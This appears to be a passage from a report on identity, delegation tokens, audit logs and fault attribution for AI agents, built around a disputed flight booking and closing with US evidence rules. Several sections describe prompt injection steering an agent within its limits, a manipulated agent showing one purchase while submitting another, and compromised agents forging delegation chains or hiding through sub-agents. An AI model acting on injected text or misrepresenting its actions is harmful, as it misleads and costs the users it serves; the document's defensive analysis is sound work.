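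Kasselman and colleagues want to use these tools for AI agents. Their draft describes an Agent Identity Management System, a model of the functions needed to manage an agent's identity and permissions, not a product or a new protocol. The draft treats an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools. Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier and short-lived credentials that prove control of it. One of the draft's contributors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the necessary standards already exist and engineers mainly need to combine them.

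Others at the IETF were interested but had reservations. The notes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), show that Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". Justin Richer, who chaired the discussion, asked what an agent that resembles a workload looks like, since some agents may not resemble one. In July 2026, the IETF group had still not begun the adoption process for the draft, because it wanted to finish its existing documents first.

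### One program, many copies

The name `flight-search` could refer to the program or to one running copy of it. Rosomakho and Salowey (2026) confirmed in a later presentation that a WIMSE identifier may apply to either. If an organisation gives all copies the same name, the name in a log identifies only the program. According to the IETF's notes from a November 2025 meeting, one participant argued that credentials need to distinguish between instances.

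OAuth has the same problem. It is a widely used standard that lets an application access someone's account without learning the password. An application registers as a "client" and uses an identifier, the `client_id`. McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* that an agent platform registers once and then runs many instances under that identifier. An airline that sees only the `client_id` cannot block one malfunctioning agent without blocking all the platform's customers. Kasselman and colleagues also put the agent's identity in the `client_id`, so their system distinguishes instances only if each one has its own `client_id`.

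The confusion came up repeatedly during 2026. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, with help from Claude, found 32 drafts related to agents and delegation from the previous six months. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were using different words, such as "agent" and "instance", for the same thing. In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the session examined the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers, including the failure to distinguish clearly between a piece of software and a particular instance of it.

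People who make this distinction may draw it in different places. The blog post *Client instances are actors not new clients* counts as instances a running container (a packaged program with its own isolated environment), an installed copy of an app and a sub-agent process, but not a user session. If one container handled 50 travellers' chats, it would be one instance under that definition and 50 under the rules of Chan and colleagues. For the disputed ticket, the container's identifier would narrow the search to those 50 conversations.

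McGuinness's proposal is closer to that of Chan and colleagues and gives each session, task or delegated workflow its own identifier. An "attester", usually the agent platform, issues the identifier and vouches for it. The identifier must be unique among the instances the attester vouches for, stay the same for the instance's lifetime and never pass to another instance. It also must not depend on the instance's cryptographic key, so that replacing the key does not make the agent look like a new one.

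In McGuinness's example, a user, Alice, has an assistant that manages issues in a project tracker. The tracker receives a token that names Alice, the platform, the instance `sess-9f2c` and its model, "atlas 7.3". If the instance malfunctions, the tracker can slow it down and the platform can shut it down without affecting other users. When the assistant starts a sub-agent on a smaller model, the sub-agent's token names both instances. A compromised agent therefore cannot hide its involvement by passing work to a sub-agent that obtains its own token.

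This resembles the ancestor links of Chan and colleagues, but only the sub-agent's token records the link to its parent, so finding all of a parent's sub-agents would require searching the logs. A sub-agent that borrowed its parent's token would not appear at all.

The two proposals also treat a change of model differently. In Chan and colleagues' proposal, a new model changes the system half of the identifier. McGuinness keeps the identifier and requires the attester to issue a new statement about the model before the instance gets another token. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire, after 30 minutes in the example. Until then, a log could list the old model even though the new one placed the order.

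McGuinness's scheme depends heavily on the attester. If the attester gives one identifier to a whole pool, nobody can tell its agents apart, and the server that issues the tokens cannot detect the mistake. An independent attester or hardware attestation could provide more assurance than a platform that vouches for itself. For an agent on a home computer, the platform may be able to confirm only which account started the session. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

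### An identity for one task or for many

A deployer also has to decide how long an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that an agent have an identity that lasts for its whole life, and that each running instance also have its own. In its summary, the coalition calls for a "short-lived, unique identity", which is hard to reconcile with a lifelong identity unless the two refer to different things.

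An identity that ends with the task improves security, because a stolen credential soon becomes useless and permission to buy one flight does not carry over to the next job. It also protects privacy, because airlines, hotels and shops that see the same identifier for years could combine their records, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Flanagan gives the example of an agent told to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without the employer finding out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that leaked activity logs could help attackers pick valuable targets and hide malicious instructions on the websites those agents use most.

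But an agent that gets a new identity for every task always appears to have a clean record. A lasting identity could show that the traveller's agent had already bought three wrong tickets, which might help prove that its deployer should have foreseen a fourth. Recording incidents against the system or the user would preserve some of this history, but might not reveal a problem in one agent's memory.

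A lasting identity can also give a false impression of continuity. The same name may cover a new model, an edited prompt and two more years of memories, so past incidents may have little to do with how the agent behaves now.

Using both kinds of identity would address many of these problems. The airline would see an identifier that lasts only for the booking, and the deployer would keep a confidential record linking that identifier to the agent's lasting identity. A court could order the deployer to disclose the link, but the airline and the hotel could not use their identifiers to combine their records. The deployer's database would be an attractive target for hackers and governments, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise about any database that links IDs to user accounts. The deployer would also have to keep the record after the instance stops. If it deleted the record before the traveller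 complained, the booking identifier would no longer lead to the agent.

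## Linking an instance to the person it acts for

The airline's records may identify one running copy of the flight-search agent without showing who authorised it. To hold the traveller to the ticket, the airline needs evidence that the traveller gave this agent permission to buy. The traveller may want the same evidence, because it could show that the permission was limited to €400.

### A delegated booking, step by step

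Kasselman and colleagues explain how an agent can obtain permission through OAuth. For the traveller's booking, the steps would be:

1. The traveller asks for a cheap flight, and the agent works out which services it needs.
2. The agent sends the traveller's browser to an authorisation server, which issues permissions for the booking service. The traveller signs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves a limited permission.
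3. The server returns a code through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and has to prove its own identity to do so.
4. The agent presents the token with its order. The booking service checks whom the agent acts for, which agent it is and what the permission covers.
5. If the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own token with a narrower permission.

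If the agent later needs more than the traveller approved, the server can send a request directly to the traveller, for example as a phone notification. A click in the agent's own window is not enough for Kasselman and colleagues unless the authorisation server turns it into a permission that others can verify.

### The fields that separate the agent from the person

The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard lets a program submit a `subject_token` for the person and an `actor_token` for the party that will act. The server then issues a new token that names both. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) lists fields that such a token could carry for an AI agent. The example below shows the main fields in two tokens issued at 09:00, one for the traveller's main agent and one for its flight search.

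| Field | Main agent's token | Flight search's token | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | traveller-482 | traveller-482 | The person the agent acts for |
| `act` | TA5:1001 | TA5:1002, with TA5:1001 nested inside | The agent now acting, and any earlier one |
| `authorization_details` | Buy one flight up to €400, search hotels, check visa rules | Buy one flight up to €400 | The permission |
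| `exp` | 10:00 | 09:15 | When the token expires |
| `cnf` | Main agent's key | Flight search's key | The key that the agent must prove it controls |
| `consent_id` | C-77 | C-77 | The traveller's original approval |

If the server left out `act`, the token would name only the traveller, and the booking service's log would look as if the traveller had bought the ticket without an agent. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. South wants services to replace it with delegation, which keeps the agent distinguishable from the user.

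The nested history in `act` is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard treats earlier agents as information only and does not require anyone to check them. Sweeney describes a flaw, reported to the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026, that lets a compromised program in the middle of a chain submit a subject token from one job and an actor token from another. The server may then sign a token for a delegation that never happened, so a genuine signature could link the traveller to an agent they never used. Sweeney proposes that the server sign a receipt at every step that identifies both tokens, both agents and the narrowed permission.

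### A delegation signed by the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the person should sign the delegation. Their design uses three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** comes from an identity provider such as Google, as in an ordinary login.
- The **agent-ID token** contains the agent's identifier and can include its documentation, capabilities and known limitations.
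- The **delegation token** refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and sets out the permission and when it expires. The user signs it.

An airline would check the signatures and confirm that the delegation token refers to this traveller and this agent. It would then have evidence that the traveller agreed, beyond the authorisation server's assertion. However, most people do not manage their own signing keys. If the agent's vendor kept the traveller's key, the traveller's signature would prove only that the vendor's system had used the key.

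The permission also has to be precise enough for a computer to enforce. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous for this, and hidden instructions can override a prompt. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules about which data and services the agent may use, which the user then reviews. "A cheap flight" might become "economy, one ticket, no more than €400". South and colleagues acknowledge that users may overlook subtle translation errors, and leave the reliability of the translation to future work. For example, a traveller who approved a rule without a cabin class would have signed a broader permission than they intended.

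South and colleagues argue that a verifiable delegation would reduce the need for courts to rely on apparent authority. An airline could check what the agent was allowed to do instead of judging by appearances. This could also help the traveller, because an airline whose system had received a €400 limit could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent could spend €1,900.

South's OpenID Foundation paper focuses more on the limits of existing tools. OAuth works well when one company controls the agent and its tools and the user is present, but less well when an agent acts hours later or makes hundreds of requests. In one example, a marketing analyst asks an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks, which takes hundreds of separate operations within seconds. Asking the analyst to approve each operation would lead them to approve them reflexively. The analyst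 could instead set limits in advance and review only unusual operations, but would then have to grant a broader permission at the start.

An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from several people with different permissions. South found no popular protocol that supports this. If the token's `sub` field names only the person who installed the agent, it does not show which colleague asked for a disputed purchase.

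### Narrower authority at each hop

Under ordinary token exchange, the authorisation server has to approve each handoff. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes that an agent should be able to create a narrower token for its sub-agent without contacting the server. Niyikiza's rule is

C(child) ⊆ C(parent),

where C is the set of actions, including their details, that a token permits. In Niyikiza's example, the first token lets an agent read two reports and search an index for an hour. The token it creates for the next agent covers one of the reports for 30 minutes.

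Suppose the traveller's main agent may buy a flight for up to €400 in economy or premium economy. It could give the flight search a limit of €300 in economy, because any purchase within those limits would also be within the original ones. If it passed on a limit of €500, the booking service would reject the token. Each agent signs the next token with its own key, and the new token includes a hash of the previous one. The booking service can therefore check the whole chain with only the first issuer's public key.

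The rule applies to each token separately. If the main agent gives two sub-agents a €400 limit each, both tokens are valid, and the sub-agents could spend €800 together unless something else tracks the total. The chain also identifies only keys. Niyikiza leaves it to whoever deploys the system to connect a key to a human or an organisation. If nobody recorded that connection, even a valid chain would not identify a defendant.

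Sweeney instead keeps a server involved at every step. The server holds the user's real credentials, carries out the agent's requests and returns only the results. This lets the user cancel the whole chain at once. But nothing works if the server is down, and a thief who broke into it could reach many users' accounts. With Niyikiza's tokens, a sub-agent might keep working until its token expires if the booking service has not received the cancellation. South suggests limiting both how long a token lasts and how many times an agent can use it. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, also favours checking without a server and would limit the size of what each agent may do.

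### When the chain crosses company boundaries

The traveller's agent, the booking agency's agent and the airline's agent may each rely on a different authorisation server. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for this situation and argues that no widely deployed system meets them all. The airline should be able to verify that each agent passed on no more authority than it had, that the presenter holds the right key, and that nobody along the way replaced the traveller with someone else.

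For each request, the airline also has to check both whether the agent may perform this type of action and whether the person it represents has a right to the particular booking. Suppose an agent is allowed to change reservations for all the agency's customers. If the airline checks only the agent's permission, a malicious customer could trick the agent into changing a stranger's flight. Security engineers call an agent misled in this way a "confused deputy".

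The airline may never have dealt with the traveller's agent platform before. Reece notes that the airline can obtain an unfamiliar company's public key automatically, but someone still has to establish that the key belongs to the real company. No protocol can remove this initial check, although the two companies need to do it only once if later keys are linked to the first.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to carry the traveller's identity across the boundary. The agent exchanges its token at its own server for a signed grant addressed to the airline's server, which checks the grant and issues a token of its own. This works only if the airline's server trusts the agent's server. Sweeney also points out that the method preserves identity but does not limit what each agent in the chain may do.

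The specification by Schwenkschuster and colleagues is the furthest along. In August 2026, it was in the final editing queue before publication as a proposed internet standard. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' framework as a starting point for its own document. The proposals by Niyikiza, Sweeney, Reece and Asor are individual drafts. In June, George Fletcher counted 32 agent-related drafts for the IETF, seven of which concerned delegation. He argued that `sub` and `act` alone are not enough to represent agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, similarly found no consistent way to represent delegated agents across token types. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, the lack of a common format for delegation chains is holding back adoption by large companies.

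### Signed purchases and company credentials

A delegation token shows what an agent was allowed to do, but a dispute over a ticket also depends on what the traveller agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in signed documents called mandates. As South describes it, the user's instruction becomes an Intent Mandate. When the agent has found a flight, the user approves the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the user has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

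Card networks have their own schemes. In Mastercard's Agent Pay, a registered agent pays with a substitute card number tied to that agent. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop can check the signature to see whether Visa has approved the agent. South also describes KYAPay, which combines verified identity information with payment details in one token so that an agent can buy from a shop where its user has no account.

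Companies need a different kind of credential. Many already have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one registered organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the codes and has developed a signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF authorises issuers, which check an organisation and give it a credential. The organisation can then have credentials issued to people who act for it, such as a finance director. If the finance director signed an agent's authorisation, a supplier could follow the signatures back through the company to GLEIF. This would help with the first-contact problem Reece describes, because an issuer has already connected the key to a real company.

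| Evidence | What it would help to prove about the ticket | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | The traveller's account gave this agent this permission | Whether the agent used this permission or another login |
| Cart Mandate signed by the traveller | The traveller's key approved this flight at this price | Whether the traveller noticed that it was business class |
| Cart Mandate created by the agent | The agent bought this flight under a particular instruction | Whether a vague condition such as "cheap" covered it |
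| Card network's agent credential | A registered agent made the purchase or used the card | What the traveller had asked for |
| Verifiable LEI | The booking agency's key belongs to a particular legal entity | What its agent did and whether it was at fault |

A mandate is most useful when its conditions are specific. If the Intent Mandate allowed only economy tickets under €400, a Cart Mandate for business class would be evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. With a vaguer condition such as "cheap flight", the parties could argue about whether a discounted business-class seat qualified.

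Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, but that number does not show how many purchases carry a signed mandate. LEIs are common among companies that trade in financial markets, where regulators often require them, but far fewer organisations have the verifiable version. Ordinary consumers cannot get an LEI, so the scheme could identify the booking agency but not the traveller.

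### Shared accounts and other logins

Many organisations have not taken the first step of giving agents their own credentials. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes sharing human credentials with agents as widespread. Members reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants use partners' logins to read email and documents for company acquisitions, and that insurers had agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In the logs, the agents' actions appeared as the humans' own. These are members' observations rather than survey results, so they do not show what share of companies does this.

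A company is normally bound by a contract whether its employee or its AI agent accepted the offer, so the difference may not matter there. It matters much more when an insurer wants to discipline an adjuster, or when a customer claims that no human looked at their case, and the log is not enough to resolve either issue.

Agents that operate a browser cause the same confusion, because they click through websites as a logged-in user would. This can happen even when an agent has its own token. Suppose the traveller's agent has a token that permits only searches, but can also use a browser in which the traveller is logged in to the airline. If the agent buys the ticket through the browser, the token is valid but wasn't used for the purchase. Reece's requirements depend on the delegated permission being the agent's only route to the service, so the deployer has to keep the user's own logins away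 from the agent.

### Stolen keys

A thief who obtains both the agent's key and its token can sign requests that look exactly like the agent's. The thief can do much less with a key limited to one €400 purchase in the next 15 minutes than with the tokens that members of the OpenID Foundation saw in use, which were valid for four months.

The first issuer's key is even more valuable to a thief, who could use it to create a new chain from the beginning and name any traveller. A court would then need evidence from outside the chain, such as when the issuer discovered the theft and whether its records contain the traveller's approval. This is one reason to keep the approval record that `consent_id` refers to and to protect it separately from the signing key.

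### An injected instruction with valid authority

Like a genuine ID, a delegation token does not help if hidden text on a web page steers the agent to an expensive seller and the purchase is within the token's limits. Reece explicitly excludes this problem from the requirements, because they limit what an agent may do but cannot prevent it from misusing authority it legitimately has.

Narrow limits still reduce the harm. With an economy-only limit, the booking service would reject a business-class ticket even if the hidden text led the agent to request one. But the attacker could steer the agent to a €390 flight when another seller offered the same one for €250. The token would then be evidence against the traveller, since the purchase was within the limits they had approved.

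Asking a human to approve each important purchase would catch more of these cases. Reece would require each approval to cover the exact details of the action and to work only once. The screen must also show the same purchase that the approval authorises. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could display the €250 flight and submit the €390 one. Even a correct record proves only what the system committed to showing the traveller, not what the traveller read or understood. And if the agent can use the traveller's own credentials, it could approve the purchase itself, and the signature would not show which of them had approved it.

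### How identifiers expose the user

Links that help a victim find a wrongdoer can also reveal the activities of people who have done nothing wrong. Like a lasting agent identity, a user identifier such as `traveller-482` lets services combine their records about a person. South and colleagues warn that the identity provider can track the user even more easily, because it handles the logins and can see which services the agent visits. Delegation chains also reveal information about other parties. An airline that receives the whole chain may learn which assistant the traveller uses and which other companies helped with the trip.

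Hiding a user's details from a service can make it easier for the authorisation server to track the user, and vice versa. Kasselman and colleagues prefer tokens that look like random strings when a service does not need the user's details. The service then has to check with the authorisation server what the token permits, which reveals each use of the token to the server. Reece wants services to check permissions without contacting the server, partly to prevent this tracking, but then the token has to carry more information that the service can read.

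**Pseudonyms.** An identity provider can give each service a different name for the same person, such as `7f3` for the airline and `c29` for the hotel. South and colleagues suggest this as a protection, but it adds complexity and does not hide the person from the provider. It would also do little when buying an airline ticket, because the airline needs the passenger's real name. Pseudonyms make more sense for searches and other actions where the service has no reason to know who the person is.

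If the agent causes harm, a court could order the provider to reveal who `7f3` is. The provider would need to keep its list of pseudonyms for as long as a deployer keeps its record of booking identifiers, and protect it equally well. The list could be encrypted and the key split between two independent organisations, so that neither could identify anyone alone. That would make abuse harder, but it would slow urgent cases, and nobody could identify the user if one organisation lost its part of the key. When a chain crosses several companies, the victim may need a separate order for each, possibly in different countries.

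A verifiable credential can let an agent reveal one fact without the rest, which is called selective disclosure. For example, the agent might show a hotel that its user is over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. South and colleagues regard such credentials as better for privacy than a central identity provider, but the credentials would need new work to match OAuth's established methods for renewing and cancelling permissions. Hiding the user's name may not prevent tracking. In some common formats, the issuer's signature is the same each time the agent shows the credential, so two hotels could compare signatures. The issuer can avoid this by supplying many single-use copies, which it then has to replace as they are used.

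The same approach can apply to the chain of agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines versions that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current agent. If only the current agent were disclosed, the airline would learn less about the traveller's other suppliers, but an investigator who started from the airline's records would need another company's help to find the earlier agents.

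**Zero-knowledge proofs** let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential. A well-designed system can produce a different-looking proof each time, so services cannot link one proof to another. The proofs take more computation than an ordinary signature, and cancelling a credential is harder when nobody can see which one the agent is using. South considers it a significant challenge to fit the proofs into existing identity standards and regulations.

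Complete anonymity would also protect the operator of an agent that emptied someone's bank account. To avoid this, the agent could attach an encrypted copy of its user's identity and prove that it is genuine. Only a designated authority could decrypt the identity, and only after a court order. The bank would not learn the user's name in ordinary use. But the user would have to trust whoever held the decryption key, much as they would have to trust a provider that kept a list of pseudonyms.

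## Records that prove what an agent did

A delegation token with a €400 limit shows what the traveller's agent was allowed to buy, but not what it asked for, what the other two agents replied or which of them picked business class. Answering those questions requires records from the time of the booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who devised the flight example, have drafted an architecture for such records and last revised it in September 2026.

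### Separate records with a shared trace

The architecture splits the record of a booking among the parties involved, with no central observer. The user's software records the request and any approvals, and each agent records its decisions, actions and handoffs. A service such as the airline's booking system records each request as it arrived, regardless of how the agent later describes it.

Every record carries the same trace identifier (`trace_id`), which travels with the messages from company to company, for example in an HTTP header or an access token. Each record also points to the earlier event that prompted it (`parent_id`), so an auditor can collect records from three companies and put them in order. The draft has four types of record. Its sample records all have these two fields, an event number, a timestamp and a type, plus the fields below.

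| Record | What it captures | Sample fields |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | No sample in the draft |
| Action | A request to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | `actor`, `on_behalf_of`, `action`, `delegation_chain`, `authorization` |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | `delegator`, `delegatee`, `scope`, `constraints` |
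| Authorisation transition | A change in what the agent may do | `previous_state`, `new_state`, `trigger`, `actor` |

In the samples, `agent-42` adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00, and the user approves write access to it at 10:02. The samples are separate illustrations, but they share a trace identifier. In a real run, that order would suggest the agent acted two minutes before it had permission, unless an earlier approval covered the action.

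The sample fields would not record enough about the flight order. They name the agent but not its model or scaffold, and they give the type of operation but not its details, so an order for business class would look the same as one for economy. The draft's optional attestation could help identify the model and scaffold by attaching signed evidence of what was running and in what configuration. If no such evidence is available, the recorder can note that.

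### Why an agent's own log is not enough

Suppose the booking agency's agent keeps its own log and signs every entry with the agency's key. The agency holds both the log and the key, so after a complaint it could delete an awkward entry, or write a better one, backdate it and sign it. A traveller who checked the signatures would still find them valid. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz consider an agent's own log useful for monitoring but insufficient to give anyone else non-repudiation.

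A log of this kind still has some value as evidence against whoever keeps it. If the agency hands over a signed entry showing that its agent misread the fare, the agency can hardly deny having written the entry. An entry that clears the agency is much less persuasive.

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent auditing service to sign the records and submit important ones to a transparency log. The operator of a transparency log can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. In a common design, the log hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers all of them. The operator signs the root and issues a receipt containing the hashes needed to get from one record to the root. A receipt needs three hashes for a log of eight records and only 20 for a log of about a million (2²⁰), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. If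 someone altered an old record, the root would no longer match the copies others had saved.

A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Where that matters, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree. A receipt proves only that the record existed in that form when the log accepted it. The record may have been false from the start, and an event that nobody registered will not appear in the log.

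To protect privacy, the log can hold only a hash of a conversation, although the entry still reveals that something happened at that time. A simpler alternative is for each agent to keep its own records and send copies to the agents it deals with. The agency could not then secretly change an entry that the airline already had, but the two companies could agree to change both copies.

### Standing at the IETF

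*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session to discuss forming a working group on auditing agents. It lists a proposed chair, an estimated attendance of 100, and six existing groups whose technology overlaps with the proposal, including OAuth and WIMSE. Thomas Fossati had pointed to "quite a lot of overlap" in an email thread that month, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*.

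The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the published history gives no reason. A general lack of interest in agents was probably not the reason, because three of the five sessions of this kind the IETF held that month were about agents.

According to Flanagan, the joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at IETF 127 in November discussed the failure to distinguish a program from one running copy of it. Audit records have the same ambiguity, because `agent-42` in the `actor` field could refer to either.

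The audit architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names in their samples as placeholders and list the specifications still to be written, including the record formats, so two companies could not exchange compatible records by following the draft alone.

### Reconstructing the flight

Suppose all three companies had kept full records of the traveller's booking, in more detail than the draft's samples. An auditor who searched for the trace identifier might find these entries.

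| No. | Time | Kept by | Type | Prompted by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Traveller's app | Interaction | | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon" |
| 2 | 09:01 | Traveller's app | Authorisation transition | 1 | Traveller approves one flight, up to €400 |
| 3 | 09:02 | Traveller's agent | Delegation | 2 | Agency's agent may buy one flight, up to €400 |
| 4 | 09:02 | Booking agency | Interaction | 3 | Message received: "Cheapest fare to Lisbon, up to €400" |
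| 5 | 09:03 | Airline | Action | 4 | Fares sent: L, economy, €210; J, business, no refunds, €390 |
| 6 | 09:03 | Booking agency | Interaction | 5 | Model's output: "Choose J, economy, €210" |
| 7 | 09:04 | Booking agency | Action | 6 | Order sent for fare J |
| 8 | 09:04 | Airline | Action | 7 | Order received for fare J, ticket issued for €390 |

The request for a cheap flight reached the agency intact, and the airline described both fares correctly. The mistake first appears in entry 6, where the agency's model combines the code for business class with the economy price. The ticket cost less than €400, so the spending limit did not stop the purchase. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing agents' errors, likewise treats an error as starting at a step that received valid inputs but produced a wrong output.

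However, entry 5 records only what the airline sent, and the agency's scaffold might have scrambled the list of fares before passing it to the model. To tell a scaffold error from a model error, the agency would also need to have kept the exact text that went into the model. Each of the four faults that could have produced the wrong ticket would leave a different trace.

| Fault | Entry that would separate it from the others |
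|---|---|
| Defective model | The text given to the model lists J as business class, but its output calls J economy |
| Careless scaffold | The text given to the model is already wrong, or no approval appears between entries 6 and 7 and the attested settings show that confirmation was off |
| Hijacked instance | The agent's record of a web page contains hidden instructions, or the airline has an order that matches nothing in the agency's records |
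| Bad instruction | Entry 1 asks for a comfortable seat, and entry 2 has no price limit |

These traces can appear together. In the example, the model misread the fare and nobody asked the traveller to confirm it, so the model and the scaffold may both have contributed. An order with no matching entry is also ambiguous, because a thief may have used the agency's credential or the agency may have deleted its own entry. A transparency log would settle this only if someone had registered the entry before the deletion.

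### When one party kept nothing

If the booking agency had kept no records, entries 4, 6 and 7 would be missing. The delegation in entry 3 and the airline's two records would still show that the agency's agent had a €400 limit, received a correct list of fares and ordered business class. That might be enough to support a claim against the agency, but it would not show whether the model, the scaffold or a hijacker was responsible, so the agency would struggle to recover its money from a supplier.

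If the airline had kept no records, the agency could produce a record of a fare list that described J as economy, and nobody could check it against what the airline had sent. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

If the agency had kept records but the traveller and the traveller's agent had not, an auditor could see the message the agency received but could not tell whether the traveller had typed it that way or the traveller's agent had changed it. For example, if the message read "comfortable flight to Lisbon", either of them could have made the mistake. When two neighbouring parties both lack records, an auditor may be able to show that one of them made the error but not which one.

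### Experiments on finding the responsible agent

The log in the flight example has eight entries and one obvious mistake. Real runs can be much longer, and several agents may make mistakes that others correct. Researchers have tested whether language models can read the logs of failed runs and identify which agent and step caused the failure.

The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human experts marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the original experiments, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step where it occurred.

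Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, got better results by checking how agents use information. Their method estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then looks for signs that the agent misread those steps, passed on an error from them or corrected one. A model then reads the whole run along with these findings and picks the decisive step. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer. An investigator who only traced the answer back to its source would have ended at the program, even though its output was correct.

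Guo and colleagues compared eight methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, using 1,228 failed runs. Theirs was the most accurate on average, identifying the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, and the analysis cost about $1.90 in total. Most of the runs came from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The researchers therefore know where each error is, but inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. The method found the right step for 80.9% of the inserted errors in one system, Magentic-One, compared with 31% of the natural failures in the hand-built teams of Who&When.

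Attribution also depends heavily on how complete the log is. Who&When records what the agents produced but not the prompts and context they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases could not be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records and told the investigating model the correct answer to each task. When they removed the inputs from the logs, the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% in identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 19% in identifying the step. A company that saves only its agents' replies may therefore be able to show which agent failed but not how.

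| Test | Information in the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original best results | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built teams | Outputs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, automatically built teams | Outputs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, inserted errors in Magentic-One | Recorded run, without the fields that reveal the error | 84.0% | 80.9% |
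| Chen and colleagues, complete records | Inputs, outputs and system settings | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, inputs removed | Outputs and system settings | 56% | 19% |

The rows cover different failures and models, so they should not be read as a ranking. How an investigator presents the log also affects accuracy. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that turning the raw log into a navigable graph raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same model, on the automatically built teams in Who&When.

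Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 failed runs disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blamed an early step because they expected the agents to start with a web search, while another analyst considered the step acceptable. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer understate how well language models do this task. When a model was sampled several times, its different answers often matched the views of different experts.

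The definition of the responsible step can change who gets the blame. In Who&When, it is the earliest decisive error, which in the flight example is the misread fare. Chen and colleagues instead define it as the point at which the failure became inevitable. If the traveller's agent was supposed to check the agency's choice before payment and missed the mistake, their definition would attribute the failure to that check. A court could hold both companies partly at fault, which neither benchmark allows.

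Experts can agree closely on a narrower question. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) had people classify the causes of failures on a software engineering test, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 Codex came close, at 0.833, when it could run the code and the tests itself. Weaker models were biased towards attributing the agent's failures to the test. A court's expert who used a tool with such a bias could not remove it by running the tool again.

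### Getting the records into court

In the United States, an electronic log is fairly easy to admit as evidence. Section 13 of UETA prevents courts from excluding a record solely because it is electronic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the log must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party claims it is. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process, or a copy an expert has checked by its hash, without first testifying in person.

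The hearsay rule can also keep records out of evidence. It generally excludes statements made outside court when a party uses them to prove that what they assert is true. Many American courts do not apply it to entries that a machine generates automatically, because no person made a statement. The rule has an exception for a company's routine business records, unless the circumstances make them untrustworthy. It also does not exclude the agency's own statements when the traveller uses them against the agency.

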